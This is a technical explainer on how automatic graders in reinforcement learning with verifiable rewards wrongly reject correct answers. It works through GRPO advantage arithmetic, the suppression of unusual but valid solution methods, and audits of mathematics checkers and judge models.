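# When graders punish correct but unconventional reasoning during reinforcement learning

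## How does a grader turn an answer into a training signal?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model answers each question several times, an automatic grader scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method relies on the grader being right, but sometimes the grader is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that marks 12/36 wrong because the answer key has 1/3.

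A model can easily give a correct answer as an unreduced fraction. Suppose the question asks for the probability that two dice add up to a multiple of three. Of the 36 equally likely rolls, 12 do, so a response that counts them ends in 12/36. Whether that answer passes depends on the software. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, ran four configurations of mathematics checkers on 2,062 unreduced fractions. One accepted all of them, two rejected all of them, and the fourth failed to parse them and returned no verdict. Xin does not count the rejections as defects, because the developers of those two checkers never claimed that they handle unreduced fractions. A model trained with either one still gets a zero for the correct answer.

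### From prompt to update

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because, mathematically, it is a probability distribution over responses. In each round of training, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, known as rollouts. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses eight per question, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses 64. The grader gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it does not. An update then changes the model's parameters to make the accepted rollouts more probable and the rejected ones less so, and the next round starts from the changed policy.

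Earlier reinforcement learning for language models took its rewards from a second model trained to predict human preferences. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain why replacing that model with a check was appealing. The reward takes little compute and needs no human annotators, and most people assumed it would be hard to game.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced the update rule that most of the research on grading errors uses, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. For rollout i in a group of G, with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage is

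A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it cannot be zero. Take eight rollouts of which the grader accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout, and a negative one pushes it down. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

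When each response gets a single reward, all of its tokens share the same advantage. Training therefore lowers the probability of every token in the dice response that ends in 12/36, including those in the correct counting. Many training runs also penalise the policy for drifting from the starting model. The policy then maximises expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probability distributions differ. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

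The formula has no term for uncertainty about the reward. *DeepSeekMath* raised this problem at the outset, noting that training methods of this family rely entirely on the reward signal. It gave the example of PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators had carefully graded individual steps of mathematical solutions, and said that about 20% of the annotations were wrong.

### Kinds of grader

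A grader is anything that scores a response during training. A verifier is a grader meant to decide whether the response is correct. One project may need several graders. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used exact string matching for one set of factual questions, a symbolic checker for mathematics, a judge model for trivia and medical questions, and code execution for programming.

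Answer checkers do most of the grading in mathematics. Xin describes them as programs that extract text from a response, normalise it and compare it with the answer key. Extraction usually means taking the contents of a box command in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics. Normalisation removes differences in spacing and typography. The checker may then compare strings, numbers within a tolerance, or algebraic expressions, and the type of comparison can affect the grade. For example, a reward function that PyTorch, a machine-learning library, provides for competition problems compares answers symbolically if the user has installed the Math-Verify package. Otherwise it strips the whitespace and compares plain strings, so 12/36 does not match 1/3.

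For code, the usual grader is a test suite, which runs the program on prepared inputs and accepts it if every test passes. A correct program that uses an unusual algorithm gets full marks as long as the tests check only its output.

Formal proof checkers work on proofs written in a language such as Lean, where a small trusted program called the kernel checks every inference. The kernel accepts any valid proof, however odd it would look to a mathematician. It certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, as Gupta and Joshi point out, and that statement may not capture the problem its author had in mind.

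A judge model is a language model used as a grader. In the simplest setup, it receives the question, a reference answer and the response's answer, and outputs yes or no. It doesn't need to see any reasoning. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* withheld the reasoning from its judge to avoid biasing it, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a verifier model built to check only whether two final answers are equivalent.

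Open-ended tasks such as medical advice have no single correct answer to compare with, so developers give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria to check one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calculates the reward by adding the weights of the criteria a response meets and dividing by the sum of all the positive weights. Suppose three desirable features carry weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a dangerous error carries −4. A response with the first two features scores 8/10, and the same response with the error scores 4/10. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses a simpler checklist and averages the verdicts, so a response that meets two of three requirements earns 2/3, whereas a single yes-or-no judge would give it zero.

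Process reward models score each step of the reasoning. With such a model, *DeepSeekMath* sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. A low score for one unfamiliar step therefore lowers the advantage of every token in that step and in the steps before it.

### Two directions of error

A false negative is a correct response that the grader rejects, and a false positive is an incorrect response that it accepts. In most RLVR work, a response counts as correct if its final answer is correct. If the designer also wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi note. The following table shows a hypothetical grader's verdicts on 100 responses.

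| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 78 | 8 (false negatives) | 86 |
| Incorrect response | 1 (false positive) | 13 | 14 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here 78 out of 79, or 99%. Recall is the share of correct responses that the grader accepts, 78 out of 86, or 91%. The false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that the grader rejects, 8 out of 86, or 9%. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average recall of 86% for rule-based mathematics checkers, which means they rejected an average of 14% of correct responses.

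In the rejected column, 8 of the 21 responses (38%) were correct, even though the grader rejected only 9% of all correct responses.

These two shares are easy to confuse, and the wording of one of the best-known figures in the field adds to the confusion. Xu and colleagues had two judge models regrade about 226,000 responses that a standard checker had marked wrong. Both judges found 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, correct. The paper's abstract, however, describes this as over 38% of "model-generated responses", which sounds like a share of everything the model wrote. The false-negative rate, meaning the share of correct responses that the checker rejected, was probably much lower. Four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems make about a million, and if the checker accepted nearly all of those outside the rejected set, it rejected roughly one correct response in ten. This estimate is rough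 because the rejected set leaves out responses with no boxed answer, and the paper does not say how many there were.

The share of rejected answers that are correct also changes with the model, even with the same grader. Suppose the invented grader marks a weaker model that gets 43 of 100 responses right, half as many as before. At the same error rates, it rejects 4 of those 43 and 53 of the 57 wrong ones. Now only 7% of the rejected answers are correct, though the false-negative rate is still 9%. A figure like 38% therefore depends on the model and the questions as well as the grader.

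How often a grader's rejections are right can also be confused with the share of wrong answers it catches. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured how well a model graded its own answers. The answers it rejected were almost always wrong, but on a set of olympiad problems it caught only 9–13% of the wrong answers.

### Form and method

A grader can reject a correct response for its form (notation, formatting, language or length) or for its method. It rejects the method when the response reaches the result in a way that the reference solution, rubric or training did not prepare the grader for. These two kinds of error need different fixes, and most of the measurements concern form.

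Xu and colleagues sorted their false negatives into seven classes with 31 subclasses, all based on how the answer is written. For example, the key has the interval (−∞, −5) and the response has the inequality k < −5, or the key has 3.14 and the response has 3,14, with a decimal comma. In another example, the key has "any odd number of participants" and the response has "odd". *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a case where the key lists ten integers and the response gives the same ten, split between two boxes. An older checking script and the Math-Verify library rejected the response, while OpenAI's o3 model, acting as judge, and a different script built for training runs accepted it.

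A checker that reads only the final answer cannot penalise the method itself. Two responses to the dice question, one listing all 36 rolls and the other arguing from remainders, earn the same reward if both end in 1/3. A grader has to see the working to penalise it, which in practice means a judge of proofs, a process reward model, or a rubric with criteria about the approach.

The method can still affect the grade indirectly, because some methods tend to produce answers in certain forms. For the probability that two dice sum to a multiple of three, counting rolls leads naturally to 12/36. Reasoning from remainders leads to 1/3, because whatever the first die shows, the second must leave one particular remainder when divided by three, and all three remainders are equally likely. A checker that rejects unreduced fractions will therefore reject answers from the counting method more often. Similarly,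 if a training run cuts off long responses and scores them as wrong, a valid but long-winded approach will fail more often than a short one.

Systematic errors like these depend on some property of the question or response, so they recur whenever that property does. A random error depends only on whether the response is correct, so it affects both dice solutions equally often and does not favour either over many rollouts.

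*Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, models training as a contest among recurring "reasoning modes". Here, a solution mode is a group of responses that solve a problem in the same way, or that reach the same one of several valid answers. Counting rolls is one mode for the dice question, and arguing from remainders is another. Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few modes.

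Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, is a common but indirect measure of what solutions a policy can still find. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a problem that the model solves one time in ten has a pass@10 of about 65%. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the most frequent answer among k samples but left pass@k unchanged, and concluded that training had mostly made the model better at settling on answers it could already reach. Pass@k does not count methods, though, so a policy that has lost all but one way of solving the dice problem can still have a perfect pass@k on it.

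## What does one wrong rejection do to a training step?

Under GRPO, one wrong rejection changes the advantages of the whole group. Suppose a policy usually solves the dice problem using remainders and occasionally by counting rolls. Of eight rollouts, three use remainders and end in 1/3, one counts rolls and ends in 12/36, and four are wrong. A correct grader accepts the first four. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are then both 0.5, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

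A checker that rejects unreduced fractions accepts only three of the eight rollouts, so the mean reward falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.48. The three remainder solutions now get an advantage of +1.29 each, and the other five rollouts get −0.77. Training pushes the counting solution down as hard as a wrong answer. It also pushes the remainder solutions up more than it should and the wrong answers down less than it should. The arithmetic would be the same if a judge model had read the working and rejected the counting solution for its method.

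The size of the damage depends on the other rollouts in the group. The table gives the advantage of one correct but unusual rollout in a group of eight.

| Other rollouts accepted (of 7) | Advantage if the grader accepts the unusual one | Advantage if the grader rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| 5 | +0.58 | −1.29 |
| 7 | 0 | −2.65 |

In the bottom row, all eight rollouts are correct, so an accurate grader would cause no update. A single wrong rejection causes an update that penalizes the unusual solution more heavily than in any other row.

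A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) showed that a negative reward lowers the logit of the token the model sampled and raises all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose that where a solution commits to a method, the model gives 70% to a token that starts the remainder argument, 20% to one that starts the count, and 10% to everything else. If the grader rejects a counting solution, the negative advantage lowers the counting token's logit, and seven-eighths of the compensating rise goes to the remainder token, which the model already preferred.

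A positive reward does the reverse, raising the probability of the sampled token and lowering that of the alternatives. The counting method therefore becomes less likely both because it was rejected and because the remainder solutions received an inflated reward. Tokens to which the policy already gave a probability near 1 barely change in either case, so most of the effect falls where several tokens were plausible.

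Zhu and colleagues derived these results for a simpler update rule than GRPO. They argue that the results carry over to GRPO because dividing by the standard deviation and clipping (a cap on how far one update can move the policy) don't change the direction of the update. They consider the redistribution a strength because penalising a wrong answer this way preserves the policy's other plausible candidates. But when the grader wrongly rejects an answer, a valid candidate loses probability.

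### Groups with no signal

The top row of the table describes a hard problem on which only one of eight rollouts is correct, and that rollout is the unusual one. It should get an advantage of +2.65, and the seven wrong ones −0.38 each. If the grader rejects it, all eight rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Correct solutions to hard problems get the largest advantages because they are rare, so rejecting one loses the most training signal.

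Groups with equal rewards are common even when the grader makes no mistakes. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged the training of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school word problems, with four rollouts per group, and 69% of the groups had equal rewards. They also proved that the true rate is always higher than the rate predicted by assuming every problem has the average pass rate. Suppose a policy passes half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Then 66% of groups of four have equal rewards, because the easy problems often produce groups that are all correct and the hard ones often produce groups that are all wrong. If every problem had the average pass rate of 50%, only 12.5% would.

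Wrong rejections can add to these groups if they come in clusters. A policy that writes one answer as an interval will probably do the same in its other rollouts, and a checker that cannot read intervals will reject them all. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked for this clustering in 24,998 groups of eight rollouts from a small Qwen model. The correlation between checker errors within a group was 0.53, so eight rollouts gave about as much information about the errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions, and nearly 0.7 for intervals and square roots.

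Xin calculated those figures from the checkers' verdicts, without human labels, and warns that rollouts for the same prompt share its difficulty as well as its answer form. Difficulty also affects the count of groups without signal. About 65% of Xin's groups had equal rewards, compared with the roughly 9% expected if all problems were equally hard, but differences in difficulty could produce much of that gap even with a perfect checker.

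Xin also recalculated the advantages after swapping one rule-based checker for another. At most 0.83% of groups contained a rollout whose advantage changed sign. This figure is low, but it covers only disagreements among four similar checkers, so it excludes correct answers that all four reject.

Nie and colleagues propose to restore the missing signal by giving each accepted rollout +1 and each rejected one −1, without comparing it to the rest of the group. In their tests with groups of four, this gave much higher accuracy than a standard group-based method. But it would not help the unusual solution to the hard problem. That solution's advantage would change from zero to −1, so training would make it less likely.

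### Random errors and the direction of training

A single update changes little, and what matters is how such errors add up over a run. Rad and colleagues worked this out for random errors. For each prompt they fix the set of modes, correct and wrong, and calculate the average change in each mode's probability. The grader rejects any correct response with probability δ_FN and accepts any wrong one with probability δ_FP. These rates combine into Youden's J, which comes from the evaluation of medical tests:

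J = 1 − δ_FN − δ_FP

A perfect grader has J = 1, and one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate has J = 0. If it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, J is negative. The hypothetical grader in the previous section, which rejected 9% of correct responses and accepted 7% of wrong ones, has a J of about 0.84.

Let p be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer to the prompt. The pass rate, meaning the share of all rollouts that the grader accepts, is then q = (1 − δ_FN) − J·p, and the standard deviation of the reward is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, a correct response has an expected advantage of J·p/σ and a wrong one −J·(1 − p)/σ. From these values Rad and colleagues derive how p changes over time:

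dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]² · (Σ y_i² + Σ z_j²)

Here η is the learning rate, y_i is the share of correct responses that belong to correct mode i, and z_j is the same for the wrong modes. Every factor apart from J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, p falls towards zero and the policy learns.
- If J is zero, the policy drifts without any systematic improvement.
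- If J is below zero, p rises towards one and the policy unlearns what it could do.

A grader that rejects 40% of correct answers at random and never accepts a wrong one has J = 0.6. In this model, training with that grader still reaches full accuracy but takes longer. When Rad and colleagues flipped rewards at random in a programming task, accuracy began to fall once J was negative, as the equation predicts.

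It is harder to say how much longer training takes. Gupta and Joshi point out that the simplest estimate, that training slows in proportion to J, is exact only if the advantage is not divided by the standard deviation σ. Take a prompt with p = 0.5 and a grader that rejects half of all correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, so that J = 0.5. Dividing by the smaller σ partly offsets the slowdown, and p falls at 58% of the speed it would with a perfect grader.

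The slowdown is worst near the end of training, when p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t instead of the 1/t² it would follow without false negatives. If nearly every answer is correct and the grader accepts every correct one, rewards hardly vary, and dividing by a tiny σ magnifies the remaining differences. False negatives keep the rewards varying even if every answer is correct, so σ stays large and training pushes less strongly against the last wrong answers.

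The equation describes one prompt at a time, and a grader with a high J overall can still have a J of zero on a particular problem. This happens if the grader always rejects the only correct method the policy knows and also rejects every wrong answer. If it accepts even a few wrong answers, J is negative for that problem, and training on it favours the wrong answers. Rad and colleagues also note that learning never starts on a prompt if the policy has no chance of producing a correct response. A reward log shows only zeros for such a prompt, just as it does for a problem whose correct solutions the grader always rejects.

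### Competition between correct methods

The same model has a less obvious consequence for problems with several valid solutions. Even with a perfect grader, the correct mode with the highest initial probability eventually takes over. The share of correct mode i changes according to

dy_i/dt = κ · y_i · (y_i − Σ y_k²), with κ = η · (J/σ) · p(1 − p)

so, when J is positive, a mode gains share only if its current share is larger than the sum of all the squared shares. In the group of eight, remainder arguments made up 75% of the correct solutions and counting 25%. The sum of squares is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625, which puts the remainder argument above the threshold and counting below it. Both methods earn the same advantage each time they appear, but the policy samples the remainder argument three times as often, so training reinforces it three times as often.

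The effect can be large within an ordinary run. In the solution to the equations for these two correct modes and a single wrong one, a policy that starts out wrong half the time has its counting share fall from 25% to about 10% by the time its error rate reaches 5%. Random grading errors don't change that figure as long as J is positive, because J and σ affect both equations only through the common factor J/σ, which changes how fast the policy moves along its path but not the path itself.

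Rad and colleagues add that this result depends on the update rule. Under natural-gradient updates, which measure step size by how much the probabilities change, the shares of the correct modes would change only through sampling noise, with no systematic drift. Ordinary GRPO causes systematic drift, so a decline in a rare method's share during training is not in itself evidence of a faulty grader.

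### When the grader rejects only one correct method

These results assume that the grader treats all correct modes alike, but a checker that rejects 12/36 and accepts 1/3 does not. Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a comparable theory for errors that depend on the response and that a policy can exploit. The following extension is original to this report and illustrates how such a theory might begin.

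Suppose the grader rejects one correct mode with probability d, always accepts the other correct modes, and always rejects wrong answers. The affected mode earns an average reward of 1 − d. The average over all rollouts is the pass rate q, so in a large group the mode's expected advantage is

((1 − d) − q) / σ

This is positive while q is below 1 − d and negative once q is above it. The table shows the expected advantages for d = 0.2.

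| Pass rate q | Other correct modes | Correct mode rejected 20% of the time | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2.00 | +1.50 | −0.50 |
| 50% | +1.00 | +0.60 | −1.00 |
| 80% | +0.50 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 90% | +0.33 | −0.33 | −3.00 |

If the grader accepts the mode four times out of five, training reinforces it on problems that the policy passes less than 80% of the time and suppresses it on those above 80%. The mode's average reward stays at 0.8, but as the rest of the group improves, the group's average rises above that. If the grader rejects the mode every time (d = 1), the mode's expected advantage is negative as soon as a response that doesn't use it passes.

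Random errors cannot cause this reversal. If the grader wrongly rejects 20% of correct responses regardless of method, even a policy that is always right passes only 80% of the time. The pass rate cannot exceed 1 − d, so the expected advantage of a correct response never becomes negative. When the errors fall on one method, correct responses that use other methods can raise the pass rate above that limit. Two graders with the same overall false-negative rate can therefore have very different effects on a rare method.

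Wrong rejections can also change which mode dominates in the long run. A policy that used only the modes the grader always accepts would earn the highest average reward, and under the equations, unlimited training leads to such a policy. The partly rejected mode disappears even if it was the most common at the start. Before that, its share can shrink while its expected advantage is still positive. At a pass rate of 50%, for example, its advantage is 0.4 lower than that of the other correct modes, in addition to the normal drift towards whichever mode is most common.

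The formula for the size of the advantage holds only for large groups, because in small ones the standard deviation varies a lot from group to group. But for independent rollouts, the break-even point is exactly q = 1 − d even in a group of eight, because advantages within a group always add up to zero.

The assumption of fixed, separate modes is more of a problem because it rules out a policy that keeps its method and changes only its notation. If the checker rejects counting solutions because they end in 12/36, the policy could learn to reduce the fraction and go on counting. That change would not help if a judge rejected the counting itself. The model also treats every prompt separately, whereas a real policy uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppressing a method on easy problems, where the pass rate is high, could make it rarer on hard problems where nothing else works, but the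 equations can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### What a KL penalty changes

The analysis so far leaves out the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rad and colleagues found that with this penalty, p no longer reaches zero or one. It settles where the push from the reward balances the pull back towards the starting model. If J is positive, p settles between zero and the initial error rate, at a point that depends on J. Random grading errors can then lower the final accuracy as well as slow training down, and as Gupta and Joshi note, training for longer does not necessarily recover the lost accuracy.

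The penalty can also change the policy when all the rewards in a group are equal. Xin points out that the reward part of the update is zero in such a group but the penalty is not. When the grader has rejected the only correct solution, the update only pulls the policy towards the starting model.

That pull gives a rare method some protection. Suppose training applies the penalty with strength β and does not divide rewards by their standard deviation. At the optimum, the policy's probability for each mode is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). Random errors lower the average reward of all correct modes equally, so the ratios between their probabilities stay the same as in the starting model. If the grader rejects one mode with probability d, that mode's probability relative to the other correct modes is multiplied by exp(−d/β).

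With d = 0.2, the rejected mode keeps about 14% of its original ratio when β = 0.1, but only about two billionths when β = 0.01. Zhu and colleagues report that training for reasoning usually uses a very low β or no penalty at all, so the penalty will rarely preserve a method that the grader keeps rejecting.

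## How often do mathematics checkers reject correct answers?

Common rule-based checkers reject between 5% and 22% of correct answers to mathematics questions, depending on the software and the dataset. On general science questions, they reject about half of correct answers. Most of the rejections that researchers have counted are due to the form of the answer, since these checkers read only the final answer. Mistakes in the answer key cause further rejections, which most audits cannot detect.

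### Recall on answers that models wrote

The 5% and 22% figures come from Huang and colleagues. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets that developers use for reinforcement learning, collected answers from several models, and had GPT-4o label whether each answer matched the key. On a sample of 1,000 labels, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators. The table shows the share of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model's correct answers that each of three checkers accepted. The last column comes from a separate test on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that covers subjects such as physics and finance.

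| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl (mostly string matching) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The 86% average recall that the paper highlights matches only the string-matching checker's recall. The other two checkers parse LaTeX and can recognise many equivalent expressions, and they average 92% and 93% on the four mathematics datasets. All three rarely accept wrong answers. At least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct, even in science.

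One rejected answer counts the points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The answer key has C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four of the n corners, and the model wrote the equivalent n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. In another case, the key has an angle as π/4 and the model wrote 45°.

Gupta and Joshi cite a separate test by Cai and colleagues that found a rejection rate in the same range. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones.

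### What the rejected answers look like

Xu and colleagues audited responses rejected by Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker. Two judge models agreed that 38.5% of these responses were correct, and the team's manual check of 200 cases supported the judges' verdicts. The audit also shows what such wrongly rejected answers look like.

Differences in language, mostly in the words and labels around an answer, caused the most wrong rejections, followed by formatting and notation. An example of a language difference is writing "1 and 3" where the key has "1,3". The table gives one example pair from each of the seven classes.

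| Class | Answer key | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language and context | 16,3,1,1 | w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1 |
| Formatting and syntax | f(x) = 2 x | f(x)=2x |
| Notation | 1 ± √19 | 1 + √19, 1 − √19 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Numerical representation | 10³ | 1000 |
| Sets and lists | (6,3),(9,3),(9,5),(54,5) | (9,3),(6,3),(54,5),(9,5) |
| Symbols | πk, for any whole number k | nπ, for any whole number n |

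The rejections in all seven classes concern form, but some of the other examples are less clear-cut. The taxonomy counts 85.71 as correct when the key has 600/7, and 1.3% when the key has 1.27%. Both answers are rounded, and a teacher who asked for an exact value could fairly mark them wrong. So the 38.5% depends partly on how strict the judges were. Requiring two judges to agree removes many individual mistakes, but it doesn't help if both are lenient about rounding.

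### Rewrites that are equivalent by construction

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin avoided the need for a judge by rewriting answer keys in ways that cannot change their meaning, then giving the rewritten versions to the checker as if a model had produced them. Any rejection of these versions is a false negative. Xin applied 43 transformations to 4,990 answers, 2,000 of them synthetic because sets and intervals are rare in the standard datasets. Some transformations deliberately changed the meaning to test for false positives. Four checker configurations returned 307,420 verdicts in total.

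The results for the meaning-preserving rewrites differed widely:

| Configuration | Returned a verdict | Accepted, of all rewrites | Accepted, of those with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Three-stage check ending in SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (the default) | 100% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 100% | 53.8% | 53.8% |

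The two Math-Verify rows are the same library, version 0.9.0, with different settings, and they disagreed on half of all the rewrites.

Xin's scoring partly explains why a string normaliser comes first here when string matching came last in Huang and colleagues' test. Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it is said to support, so the string normaliser was not scored on sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. If all four configurations were scored on all 31,266 rewrites, the string normaliser would accept about 87% and the plain-expression setting about 42%, by calculation from Xin's figures.

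The failure rate also depends on the mix of test cases. Half of the rewrites only added or changed whitespace and punctuation. Math-Verify's default setting rejected 37% of these and only about 3% of the rest, so they account for 93% of its failures. For example, it accepts ½ written as a LaTeX fraction but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. The plain-expression setting also rejected ½ when the LaTeX command set a larger typeface, and (a+5)(b+2) when the brackets had commands that adjust their size.

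Xin's breakdown suggests a simpler problem than the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, which earlier accounts had blamed, since removing a trailing full stop is much easier than programming a checker to do algebra. Hugging Face, which maintains Math-Verify, had reported that a standard checker accepts only about 94% of answer keys when it compares each key with itself.

None of these percentages estimates how often a checker fails during training because, as Xin notes, models don't produce the 43 kinds of rewrite equally often. The results also don't establish a lower bound on a reported false-negative rate near 38%, although the paper describes them that way. The 38% appears to be Xu and colleagues' figure, which is a share of rejected answers, and a rate on artificial rewrites can be higher or lower than the rate on real ones.

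Xin's follow-up study found much smaller differences on real outputs. On about 200,000 responses from a small Qwen model, exact string matching, the strictest of four rule-based configurations, accepted 24.7%, and the most lenient accepted 26.3%. The strictest therefore accepted about 6% fewer answers than the most lenient. The configurations differed from those in the first audit, and most of the answers were short and cleanly boxed.

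The losses varied by answer type. Xin had people label 5,556 of the responses, deliberately including many on which the checkers disagreed. Exact string matching was right on only 60% of answers with units, while a numerical comparison was right on all of them. For intervals and tuples, string matching was right 64% of the time, and removing differences in spacing and LaTeX commands raised that to 96%. The numerical comparison was right on only 75% of answers that ended in a full stop. The two annotators agreed on all 200 responses that both of them labelled, which Xin calls atypical for a task with ambiguous cases.

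### Rejecting, crashing and failing to find the answer

The SymPy-based check in Xin's first audit never wrongly rejected a rewrite it could process. Its only failures were errors and timeouts, and every test set except the unreduced fractions ended in one or the other. Of the four checks, it was the most accurate on rewrites it could process but the least reliable at returning a result.

If the training code turns a missing verdict into a reward of zero, a crash has the same effect on the policy as a rejection. The developer needs to distinguish them because a crash calls for a better parser or a fallback checker, while a wrong rejection calls for a better comparison. If an audit counts crashes as rejections, a checker that crashes on every wrong answer will seem to have a perfect record of rejecting them. Xin therefore reports how often each configuration returned any verdict. The SymPy-based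 check also shows that loosening a comparison can let wrong answers through. It allows a relative error of one in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 when the key had 10,000, as well as all other off-by-one answers to keys of that size or larger.

Many answers fail because the checker cannot find them in the response. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes this problem on a leaderboard that ranked open models partly on 1,324 hard competition problems. The old checker looked for the exact sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." It gave zero to a response that ended "So it's 1/9" and to responses that put the answer in a LaTeX box, as DeepSeek's models tended to do.

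Hugging Face replaced the checker with Math-Verify and regraded all 3,751 models. The average score rose by 4.66 points, which means 61 more problems marked correct per model. The Qwen models' scores more than doubled, the DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, and some models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra problems. The old checker had also failed when comparing answers, treating 1/3 as different from 0.333333 and "k = 1" as different from "1".

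These errors occurred in evaluations, so they distorted a ranking but did not affect training. They still show that a checker can penalize models very unevenly when they write their answers differently. The average loss was under five points, but one model family lost about two-thirds of its score. It is less clear whether a model that ignores a prescribed closing sentence has been wrongly rejected, because the prompt contained five worked examples in the required format and the old score partly measured whether a model followed that format. Gupta and Joshi cite another case in which the choice of extraction method alone changed scores on the MATH dataset by up to 10 points.

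### Stronger models and harder questions

Huang and colleagues also found that checkers reject a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Math-Verify accepted about 92% of the correct answers from two DeepSeek reasoning models, and a higher percentage of those from weaker models. If the trend continues, a checker that works well at the start of a training run will make more mistakes by the end.

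Huang and colleagues attribute this trend to the fact that stronger models solve complex problems that weaker ones cannot, and the answers to those problems are harder for a rule to compare. Xin cites the same result but attributes the trend to stronger models writing correct answers in more varied ways. One could test these explanations by comparing models only on questions that all of them solve. If Huang and colleagues are right, the gap between models should mostly disappear.

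The first explanation would be worse for training, because the wrong rejections would then occur on hard problems, where each one loses the most training signal. The rate of wrong rejections can rise sharply with difficulty, at least for a judge model without an answer key. In a result that Gupta and Joshi cite, such a judge rejected 49% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

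Most of these measurements use answers from models released in 2024 or early 2025. Today's models solve far harder problems, so if the trend has held, these recall figures may be too high for their answers.

### Judge models that compare answers

Judge models don't necessarily reject fewer correct answers than rule-based checkers, even though they can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle without a rule written for it. In a test by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers, while the rule-based checker rejected 10.4%. The language model also accepted a third of the wrong answers.

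Huang and colleagues found large differences between judges of the same size. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, used without special training, accepted only 72–78% of correct answers on the four mathematics datasets. It tended to overthink easy comparisons that a simple rule gets right. A model of the same size that its developers had trained for grading accepted 96–98%. The comparison somewhat favours the trained model, because it was given the question as well as the two answers, while the untrained model was given only the answers.

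Training a model specifically to judge answers can also make it too strict. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,989 expert-labelled responses in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The experts accepted differences of form, such as "sodium chloride" for "NaCl". The best specialised judge reached 89% accuracy overall and 96% in chemistry, but the specialised judges as a group were weak at recognising correct answers in unfamiliar wording. General-purpose models were more tolerant of varied wording but also more likely to accept wrong answers. When output was limited to eight tokens, some judges never produced a usable verdict.

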